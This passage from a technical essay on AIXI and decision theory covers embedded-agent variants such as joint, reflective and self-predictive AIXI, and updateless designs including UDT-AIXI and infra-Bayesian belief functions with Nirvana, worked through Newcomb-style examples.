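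Losing money in one imagined world doesn't by itself show that an agent is irrational, because for any policy one can imagine a world that punishes it. Schwarz mentions a world in which somebody gives followers of FDT only bad options. Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such worlds by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in the problem itself. This condition rules out punishing people for following FDT but allows a predictor to reward anyone who would take one box. Schwarz doubts that the condition is neutral. A causalist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

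Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to judge a choice by its average results or by the situation at hand. AIXI does well when judged by the situation at hand. In Transparent Newcomb, whatever it sees, it leaves with $1,000 more than it would have by taking one box, and in counterfactual mugging it keeps the $10 that an updateless agent pays on tails. But the intelligence score that makes AIXI a standard is an average, calculated for a whole policy before the first percept arrives. The two tests always agree in worlds that respond only to actions, but they can disagree when a predictor is involved. Defenders who then judge AIXI's choice only by the situation at hand give up the kind of test that made AIXI the standard.

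## Models of AIXI as part of its world

AIXI's equation takes actions as inputs, so none of its hypotheses describes a world in which some machine computes those actions. This hardly matters for a chess program, but it may matter for a robot, whose computer is a physical object that can overheat, break or have copies elsewhere. Researchers have built several variants of AIXI that can learn about themselves, mostly to deal with hardware faults and other agents. Some of these variants treat their next action as evidence about the world, which AIXI never does.

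### The anvil problem

Critics have suggested that a physical AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. It could learn to protect its cameras and arms, because damage to them changes its percepts in ordinary ways, but it could not learn in the same way to protect the computer that chooses its actions. One of AIXI's programs could simulate this computer in detail and predict that an anvil would flatten it, but the program would still receive AIXI's next action as input afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an obstacle to a theory of embedded agents, which must reason about themselves as physical systems with modifiable parts.

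Hutter has doubted that AIXI would destroy itself in this way, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly took care of their heads. Whether he is right depends on what AIXI does after its body performs an action that AIXI didn't choose. The equation alone doesn't settle this, because it defines AIXI's behaviour only for histories that AIXI's own choices can produce.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its computer and make it malfunction. Suppose that working properly in a room is worth 10, malfunctioning there is worth 0, and staying out is worth 5. If radiation makes the robot malfunction on 60% of its visits, a visit is worth 4 on average, so the robot should stay out.

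The simplest extension of AIXI records the actions that the robot actually performed. From these records, the robot correctly learns that proper actions in the room earn 10 and improper ones earn 0. It then plans to act properly, expects 10, and goes back into the room every time. As Wyeth puts it, "deliberation crowds out prediction." The robot never predicts its own malfunctions because it doesn't predict its actions at all.

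At every step, Wyeth and Hutter's off-policy AIXI recalculates the actions it would have chosen in response to its past percepts, and enters those in its history in place of the actions its body performed. The robot's history then shows proper work on every visit, followed by a reward of 10 on 40% of visits and 0 on the rest. The robot therefore estimates an expected reward of 4 for entering the room, and stays out.

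A short theorem shows that this works in general. Let $\mu(e\mid a')$ be the probability of percept $e$ after the performed action $a'$, and let $f(a'\mid a)$ be the probability that an intended action $a$ comes out as $a'$. For a single step, the two combine into a new environment

$$\mu_f(e\mid a)=\sum_{a'}f(a'\mid a)\,\mu(e\mid a')$$

which takes intended actions as its inputs. Off-policy AIXI, acting through faulty hardware in $\mu$, receives the same percepts with the same probabilities as ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$ with perfect hardware. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is on AIXI's list of environments, and AIXI can learn about its own faults as it learns about anything else.

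This gives engineers a way to teach the agent the danger of dropping an anvil on its computer. They could first tamper with the computer harmlessly, so that the agent learns how physical interference changes its actions. It could then infer that crushing the computer would corrupt its actions permanently. An agent without this training might still drop the anvil.

In the remedy, the intended action causes the performed one, which causes the percept, and the agent estimates both causal links from experience. Because this involves no acausal reasoning, the anvil problem is evidence against AIXI as a full account of agency, but not evidence for UDT or FDT.

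### The Heating Up game

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which the agent's thinking affects the outcome. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take a single prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10, but working out how to crack the box requires a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

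None of AIXI's programs can represent this game, because they receive the agent's actions but not the heat it gives off while choosing them. An agent that already had the solution in memory would earn 10, while one that computed it might earn 0. Soares also finds it unclear how to score an agent here, because whether it could have cracked the box without overheating depends on its hardware.

Wyeth doesn't think the example is good. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, then starting a computation is one of its actions, and it will learn that heat follows. If it has no such control, the game is somewhat unfair to it, though it could still learn from experience to predict that it will heat up. Wyeth prefers a version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't intend. That version has the same structure as the radioactive room.

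Wyeth's reply covers approximations that learn about their hardware from outside, but Soares has another objection to approximations. A predictor that includes only programs taking at most $t$ steps per turn needs more than $t$ steps per turn to run them all, so any world that contains the predictor also takes more than $t$ steps. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Wyeth accepts that the theory of AIXI can't directly deal with limited computing power, since an agent that can compute anything never needs a calculator or a scratchpad. He asks instead how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. He admits that this may be a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded.

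Heating Up does not support UDT either. Two agents with identical policies can earn different rewards in it, so an agent would have to choose both the best policy in advance and how to compute it.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis is a program that generates both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a hypothesis a "universe" because it describes the agent and everything around it.

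If a universe predicts actions, then the agent's actions are evidence about which universe it is in. Let $w(\nu\mid h)$ be the weight of universe $\nu$ after history $h$. When the agent considers action $a$, the weight becomes

$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}$$

where $\xi$ is the mixture of all the universes. A universe in which the agent was likely to do $a$ gains weight, and one in which it was unlikely to do $a$ loses weight. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of the sequential evidential decision theory of Everitt and colleagues. For AIXI, this factor is missing, because its programs don't assign probabilities to actions.

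Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Suppose the agent divides its belief among four kinds of universe:

| Agent's action | Opaque box | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One box | full | 0.3 |
| One box | empty | 0.1 |
| Both boxes | full | 0.1 |
| Both boxes | empty | 0.5 |

Given that the agent takes one box, the probability of a full box is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so one-boxing is worth $750,000. Given that it takes both boxes, the probability is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so two-boxing is worth about $167,667. An agent that used the overall probability of 0.4 for both actions would compare $400,000 with $401,000 and take both boxes.

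With the usual amounts in the boxes, joint AIXI takes one box whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. For AIXI, the same threshold applies to the weight of programs in which the action determines the contents. Joint AIXI can take one box without such programs, even if it believes that the predictor filled the box long ago, because a single program can generate both the forecast and the choice.

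This depends on a prior that links the agent to its environment. Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs "decoupled" if the weight of every universe equals the weight of its agent part times the weight of its environment part. They prove that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs acts exactly like an ordinary one. In the table, one-boxing and a full box each have a total weight of 0.4, so decoupled beliefs would give the first row 0.16 instead of 0.3.

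Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a universal prior never has decoupled beliefs. A program that describes two similar agents can reuse code, so it is shorter and gets more weight than one that describes two unrelated agents. Similar agents are common, since agents may share a designer or a base model, or may independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. However, a link can exist without being strong enough to matter in a given choice. The strength of the link depends on program lengths, so joint AIXI's answer to Newcomb's problem may also vary with the universal machine.

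### An environment that joint AIXI may fail to learn

Wyeth and Hutter use a simple environment to show that learning is harder for Joint AIXI than for AIXI. The agent sends a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because its list of programs includes one that copies bits, and that program never makes a wrong prediction.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, its predictions of the copied bit never converge to certainty, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies shrinks to zero. The sequence must be uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses it to cause this failure.

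The universal prior contributes to this failure because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Some programs stop producing output, and the missing probability corresponds to the sequence ending. Normalisation removes the gap by dividing each prediction by the total:

$$\hat\xi(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid h)}$$

For example, if the correct bit has probability 0.60, the wrong bit 0.01 and the end of the sequence 0.39, normalisation raises the probability of the correct bit to about 0.98. With normalisation, the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that never stops, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

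Together, the two results show what goes wrong in the copying environment. Normalisation repairs the predictions, so the agent must eventually give the wrong bit very little probability compared with the right one. The remaining error is that the agent repeatedly expects the world to be about to end. This error need not lead to a bad choice, since the agent would still prefer to send a 1 if it thought the end equally likely after either bit.

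Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send a 1 every time. A short program generates that endless series of ones, so the universal prior learns it easily. Joint AIXI would fail only if it departed from the best policy in an uncomputable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, so their theorem is weak evidence that it would fail in practice.

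Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that avoids the adversarial failure. It uses the same joint programs but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts, so no program loses weight for predicting actions badly. It learns any environment that AIXI's mixture learns. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory but to update those weights by causal standards.

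### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee because its situation isn't realizable. Its hypotheses are programs, but the agent is uncomputable, so no program on its list generates its actions. Adding the agent's policy to the list doesn't solve this, because the agent would then plan with a different list and might follow a different policy. The list has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the policy the agent follows when planning with that list.

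In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such a list using what they called a reflective oracle. Computer scientists had long studied oracles that answer questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. A halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, but a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle itself. Each question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number $q$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $q$ and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

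Letting the oracle randomise prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so neither fixed answer can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomise.

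Reflective AIXI is AIXI with a reflective oracle, and its list of environments contains every program that can consult the oracle. To choose between two actions, it uses the oracle to compare their expected rewards. If they are equal, it may choose at random. This makes reflective AIXI a program that consults the oracle, so its list includes environments that contain other reflective AIXI agents. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle, although it can't tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI.

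Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. There are many reflective oracles, which can break ties differently, and none is the obvious choice. The agent is therefore an ideal only relative to an arbitrary choice of oracle, as well as of universal machine. The choice of oracle may matter in practice, since Wyeth suggests that games between copies would call for a specially selected "cooperative" oracle.

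### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents like itself, but it plans its own actions instead of predicting them. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues investigated whether an ideal agent could rely on predicting its own actions instead of planning exhaustively. They were motivated by programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search ahead for good moves and then train a network to predict the moves the search found, so that they don't have to repeat all the work.

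Self-AIXI keeps one mixture $\xi$ of environments and another mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. It picks the action with the highest value, assuming that $\zeta$ will generate all its later actions. Each choice is therefore at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as the one $\zeta$ predicted. The choice then enters the history, so $\zeta$ learns to predict these better choices and the agent improves on them in turn. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

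Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the mixture $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which they left for future work. Wyeth reports that reflective oracles can satisfy this assumption, as do Meulemans and colleagues. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it may misjudge the results of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth objects that this condition is inscrutable and nearly assumes the conclusion.

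Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, $\xi$ on percepts and $\zeta$ on actions. Its own action therefore tells it nothing about a predictor or a twin. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines a single joint mixture, as in joint AIXI, with a reflective oracle and one-step planning. At time $t$ it picks

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t},\,a\Big]$$

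where $\gamma_i$ is the discount applied to the reward at step $i$. The formula has only one maximum, because the agent predicts its later actions instead of choosing them now.

| Agent | What it predicts | Actions it plans | Can its list contain its own policy? | Is its next action evidence about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | percepts | all | no | no |
| Joint AIXI | percepts and actions, jointly | all | no | yes |
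| Reflective AIXI | percepts | all | yes, inside an environment | no |
| Self-AIXI | percepts and actions, separately | the next one | yes, with a reflective oracle | no |
| Self-reflective AIXI | percepts and actions, jointly | the next one | yes | yes |

The last two agents in the table are more alike than they appear. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. The constant factor matters less over a long lifetime, but an agent may face Newcomb's problem only once, and its initial bias can then decide its choice.

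Self-reflective AIXI can also handle faulty hardware. In the radioactive room, it learns that it malfunctions on 60% of its visits, so it values entering at 4 and stays out. Wyeth shows that its estimates become accurate if every action has some fixed chance of occurring by accident. Self-reflective AIXI does worse than off-policy AIXI if somebody has swapped two of its controls. Off-policy AIXI learns to press the wrong button on purpose, whereas self-reflective AIXI selects the action it wants and gets the other one. Wyeth considers this acceptable, since a decision theory is meant to identify the action an agent should want.

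### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its future actions may predict them wrongly. In Wyeth's sink-or-swim example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to move from one island to another. Once in the water, it could swim across or choose to sink and drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, drowning is worth 0 and staying put is worth 5. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 10. Self-reflective AIXI instead predicts how it would behave in the water. If it assigns a probability of only 0.4 to swimming, it values jumping at 4 and stays where it is. It never gets into the water, so it never learns that it would have swum.

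These are the same numbers as in the radioactive room, where the robot does fail 60% of the time. AIXI trusts itself in both cases, which is right for the swimmer but wrong for the robot. An agent that distrusts itself correctly avoids the room but may never leave the island. Experience can correct the robot's excessive trust, because the robot keeps entering the room, but it can't correct the excessive distrust of a swimmer who stays on the island. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get stuck in the same way, though it fears a hostile environment and the swimmer fears its own future choices.

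Wyeth tried to prove that a modest amount of self-trust is enough. His main theorem is that if the true environment is deterministic and the agent is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule, then its policy is nearly optimal. The embedded agent would then lose almost nothing when it is actually separate from its environment. Wyeth regards this as a test that any theory of embedded agency should pass.

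Wyeth has since added a note, still there in late May 2026, that the theorem is "currently broken". One step in the proof replaces the agent's estimates with the values of the best possible actions, but the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take. He thinks cooperative oracles might allow a repair, but doubts the theorem is true as stated.

The sink-or-swim example shows why confidence may not help. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and that under this rule it stays on the island. Jumping is then impossible in the universes that make up the 99%, so conditioning on jumping leaves only the remaining 1%. If the agent sinks in most of these, jumping looks bad and the rule does recommend staying, even if the agent's confidence rises to 99.9%.

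This resembles Schwarz's complaint that FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible. Self-reflective AIXI avoids an outright contradiction because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so it never divides by zero. But its estimate for an action it is almost certain not to take may depend entirely on unlikely universes that it has had no chance to test.

In a related positive result, Meulemans and colleagues report that, under additional assumptions about the mixture, agents planning any fixed number of steps ahead converge to full planning. This doesn't repair Wyeth's theorem, which was meant to replace assumptions about behaviour off the usual path with a simple condition on self-trust.

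### Evidential but not updateless

An agent that predicts its own actions can still reason causally instead of evidentially. It could use the joint mixture to learn about the world and then treat its next action as an intervention that leaves its beliefs about hidden facts unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this option and give two reasons for preferring evidential reasoning. It allows cooperation between similar agents that causal agents can't achieve, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason is about convenience, and a causalist could answer the first by saying that cooperating with a twin is irrational however good the outcome. These models of an embedded AIXI therefore make evidential reasoning natural, but they don't prove that it is required.

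Even so, they weaken the argument that because AIXI does without acausal reasoning, an ideal agent doesn't need it. AIXI does without it partly because its hypotheses don't predict its actions, so its actions can't be evidence. Hutter himself co-authored both the paper on joint AIXI and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which presents its evidential agents as a potential gold standard for embedded agents that learn alongside one another.

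The form of AIXI's rule also doesn't reliably show whether an agent reasons acausally. Meulemans and colleagues point out that one can take an embedded agent's evidential predictions, turn them into a single environment that takes actions as inputs, and give that environment to an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent maximises expected reward as AIXI does, but makes the same choices as the embedded agent because the evidential reasoning is now in its model of the world instead of its decision rule. In the Newcomb example, its environment would fill the box with probability 0.75 after one-boxing and about 0.17 after two-boxing.

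None of these models is updateless. Joint AIXI discards every universe that conflicts with what it has seen, so it takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb and the $10 in the coin game, as AIXI does. Self-reflective AIXI does the same, because a reflective oracle helps an agent predict itself but doesn't stop it from updating. Someone could therefore accept that embedded agents should reason evidentially and still reject updateless decision theory.

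These models omit updateless agents, but this is little evidence against updatelessness because the researchers didn't argue that updating is correct. Wyeth and Hutter put UDT beyond the scope of their paper because they wanted the most direct modification of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues set aside FDT and the version of EDT that treats a whole policy as evidence, because both are hard to formalise in their setting and have little connection to current prediction models.

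## Attempts to make AIXI updateless

An updateless AIXI would use its prior to choose one complete policy and always follow it. Its hypotheses would have to include worlds that respond to that policy. One way to do this is to let AIXI's programs query the policy. Another is to replace probability distributions with sets of distributions, which lets the agent still use ordinary environments.

### Programs that query the policy

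The direct design is called UDT-AIXI. A policy takes a finite string of observations and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment takes the policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. As it runs, the environment can query an oracle for what the agent would do after any string of observations, including strings that never occur. The agent's past actions are included in its observations only if it sees them, so the design also covers an agent that can't tell what it did.

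The agent then picks

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu(\pi)$$

where $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the expected reward when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ and $\nu$ can query $\pi$. AIXI's alternating sums and maxima have given way to a single maximum over whole policies. A program for Transparent Newcomb would ask what the agent does on seeing the million, and fill the box accordingly. With a perfect predictor, leaving the thousand is worth $1,000,000 in that program and always taking both boxes is worth $1,000.

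The first difficulty is finding the best policy. One can treat the search as a game with a separate player for each string of observations, all maximizing the same total reward. The best deterministic policy is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own action. But poor policies can be equilibria too. Suppose a program computes what the agent would do on seeing red and on seeing green, and gives a reward of 10 if both answers are "stag", 4 if both are "rabbit" and 2 if they differ. Answering "rabbit" twice is an equilibrium, because changing one answer lowers the reward from 4 to 2. An oracle that guarantees only an equilibrium may therefore leave the agent with a poor policy, and Taylor's theorem about causal agents left the same gap.

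Randomisation causes a different failure when a program queries the policy twice with the same observations and gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Always going left or always going right gets a reward of 1. In ordinary game theory, an agent can mix two equally good actions without lowering its expected reward. Here, each query draws a fresh action, so an agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected reward of only $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 for an even mix. A reflective oracle may randomise afresh on every call, so an agent that uses one can make this mistake.

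The agent should randomise once, over complete deterministic policies, and use the chosen policy everywhere. Storing a complete policy may take infinitely many bits, so UDT-AIXI's designer tried recording each answer when a program first requests it. This fails for programs that never halt. AIXI with a reflective oracle queries the oracle for its environments' next output instead of running them, so it never observes which answers the program received. It can recover the answers if their length stays below a computable limit. But if a program might make infinitely many queries in a single turn, the designer knew of no way to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

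The designer's other idea was a new kind of oracle that draws one full set of answers at random and takes every answer from that set. Proving that such an oracle exists requires a fixed point, and the usual theorem, due to Shizuo Kakutani, applies only to compact spaces. The designer concluded that the relevant space isn't compact under any natural topology, and withdrew an earlier result that depended on compactness, except for games with finitely many players and moves. That conclusion looks mistaken, because a full set of answers is an infinite sequence of yeses and noes, and the probability distributions over such sequences form a compact space under the standard topology of weak convergence. UDT-AIXI is unfinished and could still fail for another reason, but nobody has shown it to be impossible.

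### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents in settings where realizability fails, meaning that none of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy presented environments that predict the agent as a special case of this problem. The agent can't fully predict such an environment, because it could then use its prediction to do the opposite of what the environment forecast.

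An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members. Such a hypothesis can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it can require every second bit in a sequence to be 0 and leave the others unconstrained, even if they are uncomputable. An ordinary Bayesian must also assign probabilities to the other bits, and may get them badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over these sets, just as AIXI has a prior over programs.

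The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest score. If it believes only that a bit will be 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, a ticket that pays $10 on a 1 is worth 0.3 × $10 = $3, and a ticket that pays $10 on a 0 is worth 0.55 × $10 = $5.50. These values add up to $8.50, even though the two tickets together are certain to pay $10. A Bayesian's values would add up to $10, so this rule differs from AIXI's.

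### Newcomb's problem with Nirvana

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in Kosoy and Appel's series, uses worst-case choice to turn a policy-dependent problem into an ordinary one. It adds an imaginary observation called Nirvana, which brings infinite reward and ends the history. For Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the construction goes as follows:

1. Make one copy of the problem for each policy the agent might have, and write that policy into the copy as the one the predictor reads. Each copy now responds only to actions.
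2. In every copy, send the agent to Nirvana if it acts against the written-in policy.
3. Put all the copies into one set, and value each policy by its worst case.

| Policy the predictor reads | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | Nirvana |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $11,000 |
| Worst case | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The agent takes one box. Each copy includes the predictor's 1% error rate, so the agent reaches Nirvana only if the predictor reads the wrong policy, not if it makes a bad forecast by chance.

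Without Nirvana, the top right entry would be $991,000 and the bottom left $10,000. The worst cases would then be $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the agent would take both. An infinite entry can't be the worst case, so the infinite reward removes the copies in which the predictor has read the wrong policy. This changes the answer even though the agent never receives the reward. In this problem, an evidential agent that gives those copies no credence reaches the same result.

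A finite bonus may be too weak. In Transparent Newcomb with the same predictor, suppose that Nirvana is worth $2,000,000 and the agent plans to leave the thousand whenever it sees the million. If the predictor instead reads the agent's policy as "always take both", the agent finds an empty box 99% of the time and collects $1,000. The other 1% of the time, it sees the million, leaves the thousand and reaches Nirvana. Its expected payoff is $990 + $20,000 = $20,990. The agent judges its policy by this worst case, so it would give up the game for a sure $30,000, even though the policy is really worth $990,010. Kosoy and Appel note that a bounded reward works only if the predictions concern situations that aren't too unlikely or too far in the future.

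### Updating that keeps the original plan

An agent that chooses a policy in advance doesn't need to update, but Kosoy and Appel also wanted a step-by-step rule. Updating each distribution in the set separately doesn't work, because the agent may then abandon its plan. Their rule also tracks the utility the agent would have received in branches that its observations have ruled out.

For example, in the coin game, a policy of refusing $10 on tails earns $1,000 on heads. After tails, each copy of the game consists of a fixed credit for heads plus the tails outcome, which still has a weight of one half.

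| Policy the predictor reads | Credit for heads | Agent refuses | Agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 500 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 | Nirvana |
| Take | 0 | Nirvana | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The worst case is 500 if the agent refuses the money and 5 if it takes it, the same values as before the toss, so it refuses even though it knows the coin landed tails. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves more generally that if the agent prefers one continuation to another after updating, it would also have preferred it at the start, given what it does in the other branches.

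So the agent updates but still behaves like an updateless agent. An AIXI-style update, by contrast, discards the first column. The mathematics doesn't settle whether an agent *ought* to care about that column, which is the old dispute about the coin game.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

The basic Nirvana device fails in Transparent Newcomb when prediction is perfect. Suppose again that the agent plans to leave the thousand if it sees the million, but the written-in policy that the predictor reads is "always take both". The box is then certain to be empty. The agent takes both boxes, as the written-in policy also requires, and collects $1,000. It never sees the million, so it never gets the chance to prove the predictor wrong. Its worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, and it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

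Kosoy and Appel use this difference to classify hypotheses. A belief function assigns to each policy a set of probability distributions over histories. They distinguish the following kinds:

- A belief function is *causal* if some set of ordinary environments, which respond only to actions, could have produced it. These environments may include Nirvana.
- It is *pseudocausal* if it contains no Nirvana and what the agent would do in situations of probability zero makes no difference. More exactly, if a distribution is possible under one policy, and a second policy could produce all of its histories, then it must be possible under the second policy too.
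- It is *acausal* if it contains no Nirvana, with no further restriction on how outcomes depend on the policy. Every pseudocausal belief function therefore also counts as acausal.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates the pseudocausal condition. An agent who always takes both boxes can find the large box empty and take both. An agent who leaves the thousand only when the large box is full would also take both on finding it empty, but a perfect predictor never leaves it empty for that agent.

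Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal belief function into an equivalent causal one. The remaining acausal ones can be handled by letting Nirvana have an infinitesimal probability that still counts as infinitely good. Another fix is to make the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, in a way the predictor anticipates, so that there is always some chance of detecting a misread intention.

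All belief functions must also meet a continuity condition, which requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect now. The table sorts the main cases. In XOR blackmail, a predictor demands money only if either a disaster has already happened or the agent will pay, but not both. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, and in this version the agent can pay for a coin toss that Death can't predict.

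| Problem | Updateless choice | Narrowest class that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | pseudocausal |
| Coin game | refuse the $10 | pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | don't pay | pseudocausal |
| Death in Damascus | buy the coin toss | pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, fallible predictor | leave the thousand | pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | leave the thousand | acausal |
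| Repeated Newcomb, box filled only for those who will one-box forever | one box | none, because it breaks continuity |

A predictor who checks only the next 100 rounds would satisfy the continuity condition. The absent-minded driver problem is missing because the framework assumes that the agent remembers its history.

Perfect predictors are harmless when the agent makes a bad situation worse to avoid being in it, as in XOR blackmail, because a false prediction puts the agent in the situation where it can refute the prediction. They cause trouble when the agent has to make a good situation worse to reach it, because a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could refute the prediction.

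For problems that meet the continuity condition, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the original policy-dependent environments. If there is only one such environment, UDT chooses the same policy. Kosoy told AXRP that UDT had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. That is a strong claim, because one line is enough to define the policy with the highest expected reward in a known policy-dependent environment. The new parts of infra-Bayesianism are the consistent update, the translation into ordinary environments and a link to the theory of learning.

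### Rewards for defying a prediction

Later infra-Bayesian work derives Nirvana from a more general rule, which gives maximum utility to any possibility that the agent's action contradicts. This makes the device look less arbitrary, but it also reveals a hazard. Suppose that going left is worth 0.4 and going right 0.5, and that a cosmic ray can corrupt the agent's decision and make the outcome worth 0. The agent's only distribution says that it goes left with probability 0.999, and that otherwise a ray makes it go right. If contradictions are worth 1, the two actions come out as

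- left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006
- right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent goes right only because its beliefs gave that action a low probability. Wyeth's swimmer has the opposite problem and may avoid an unlikely action because of a few strange universes.

To behave sensibly, the agent needs hypotheses that leave its own choice open instead of predicting it. Suppose it uses one distribution for an agent that intends to go left and another for an agent that intends to go right, with a 0.001 chance that a ray reverses either intention. Intending to go left is then worth 0.4006 and intending to go right is worth 0.5005, so the agent goes right, now for a good reason. If going right really does bring the rays, then under the second distribution the agent goes right and is hit, so it chooses left instead.

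### A plain rule and what it can learn

These constructions weaken the argument that updateless reasoning is useless because AIXI's decision rule is plain. UDT-AIXI would still maximise expected reward under a prior, and the infra-Bayesian agent maximises a worst case. Neither rule refers to copies or predictors. The dependence on predictions is in the hypotheses, much as Meulemans and colleagues could move evidential reasoning out of the decision rule and into an agent's model of the world. However, both rules differ from AIXI's. UDT-AIXI's rule ranges over whole policies, and the infra-Bayesian rule needs pessimism, an imaginary reward and an update that keeps track of branches the agent knows to be unreal.

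They also leave open whether an agent could acquire the right hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel call a class of hypotheses learnable if some policy, adjusted to how far ahead the agent looks, has a worst-case value on each hypothesis that approaches that of a policy designed for it as the agent looks further ahead. They prove that the best policy for any prior that gives weight to every hypothesis in a learnable class will learn that class. This result has the same form as Hutter's theorem about self-optimising policies, and neither identifies which classes qualify. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* concedes that its treatment of the Newcomb-like problems is "cheating, in a sense", since it gives the agent the correct hypothesis from the start.

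The framework assumes that the agent knows what it would do after every possible history, which Kosoy and Appel describe as a theoretical gold standard that real agents don't meet. Repeated Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor suggests how much this assumption matters. If an agent plans to leave the thousand in some rounds and take both boxes in others, it finds the million in the rounds where it plans to leave the thousand and an empty box in the rest. Its record therefore never shows it taking both boxes after seeing the million. The record would look the same if somebody filled the box at random and the agent always left the thousand when it saw the million. To tell these worlds apart, the agent has to know what it would have done if the empty boxes had been full. A predictor who sometimes errs makes this easier, because the agent then occasionally sees the million when it plans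 to take both boxes, and its record shows it taking both.

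## Copies, opponents and simulators

Most agents will meet other agents, though few will meet a near-perfect predictor. If an opponent runs the same program as the agent or has a good model of it, the agent's environment depends on what the agent would do, as it does with a predictor. Against an exact copy, AIXI's rule can leave both players worse off than they need to be. Agents that AIXI never meets may also influence it, because some of its hypotheses contain them.

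### AIXI against AIXI

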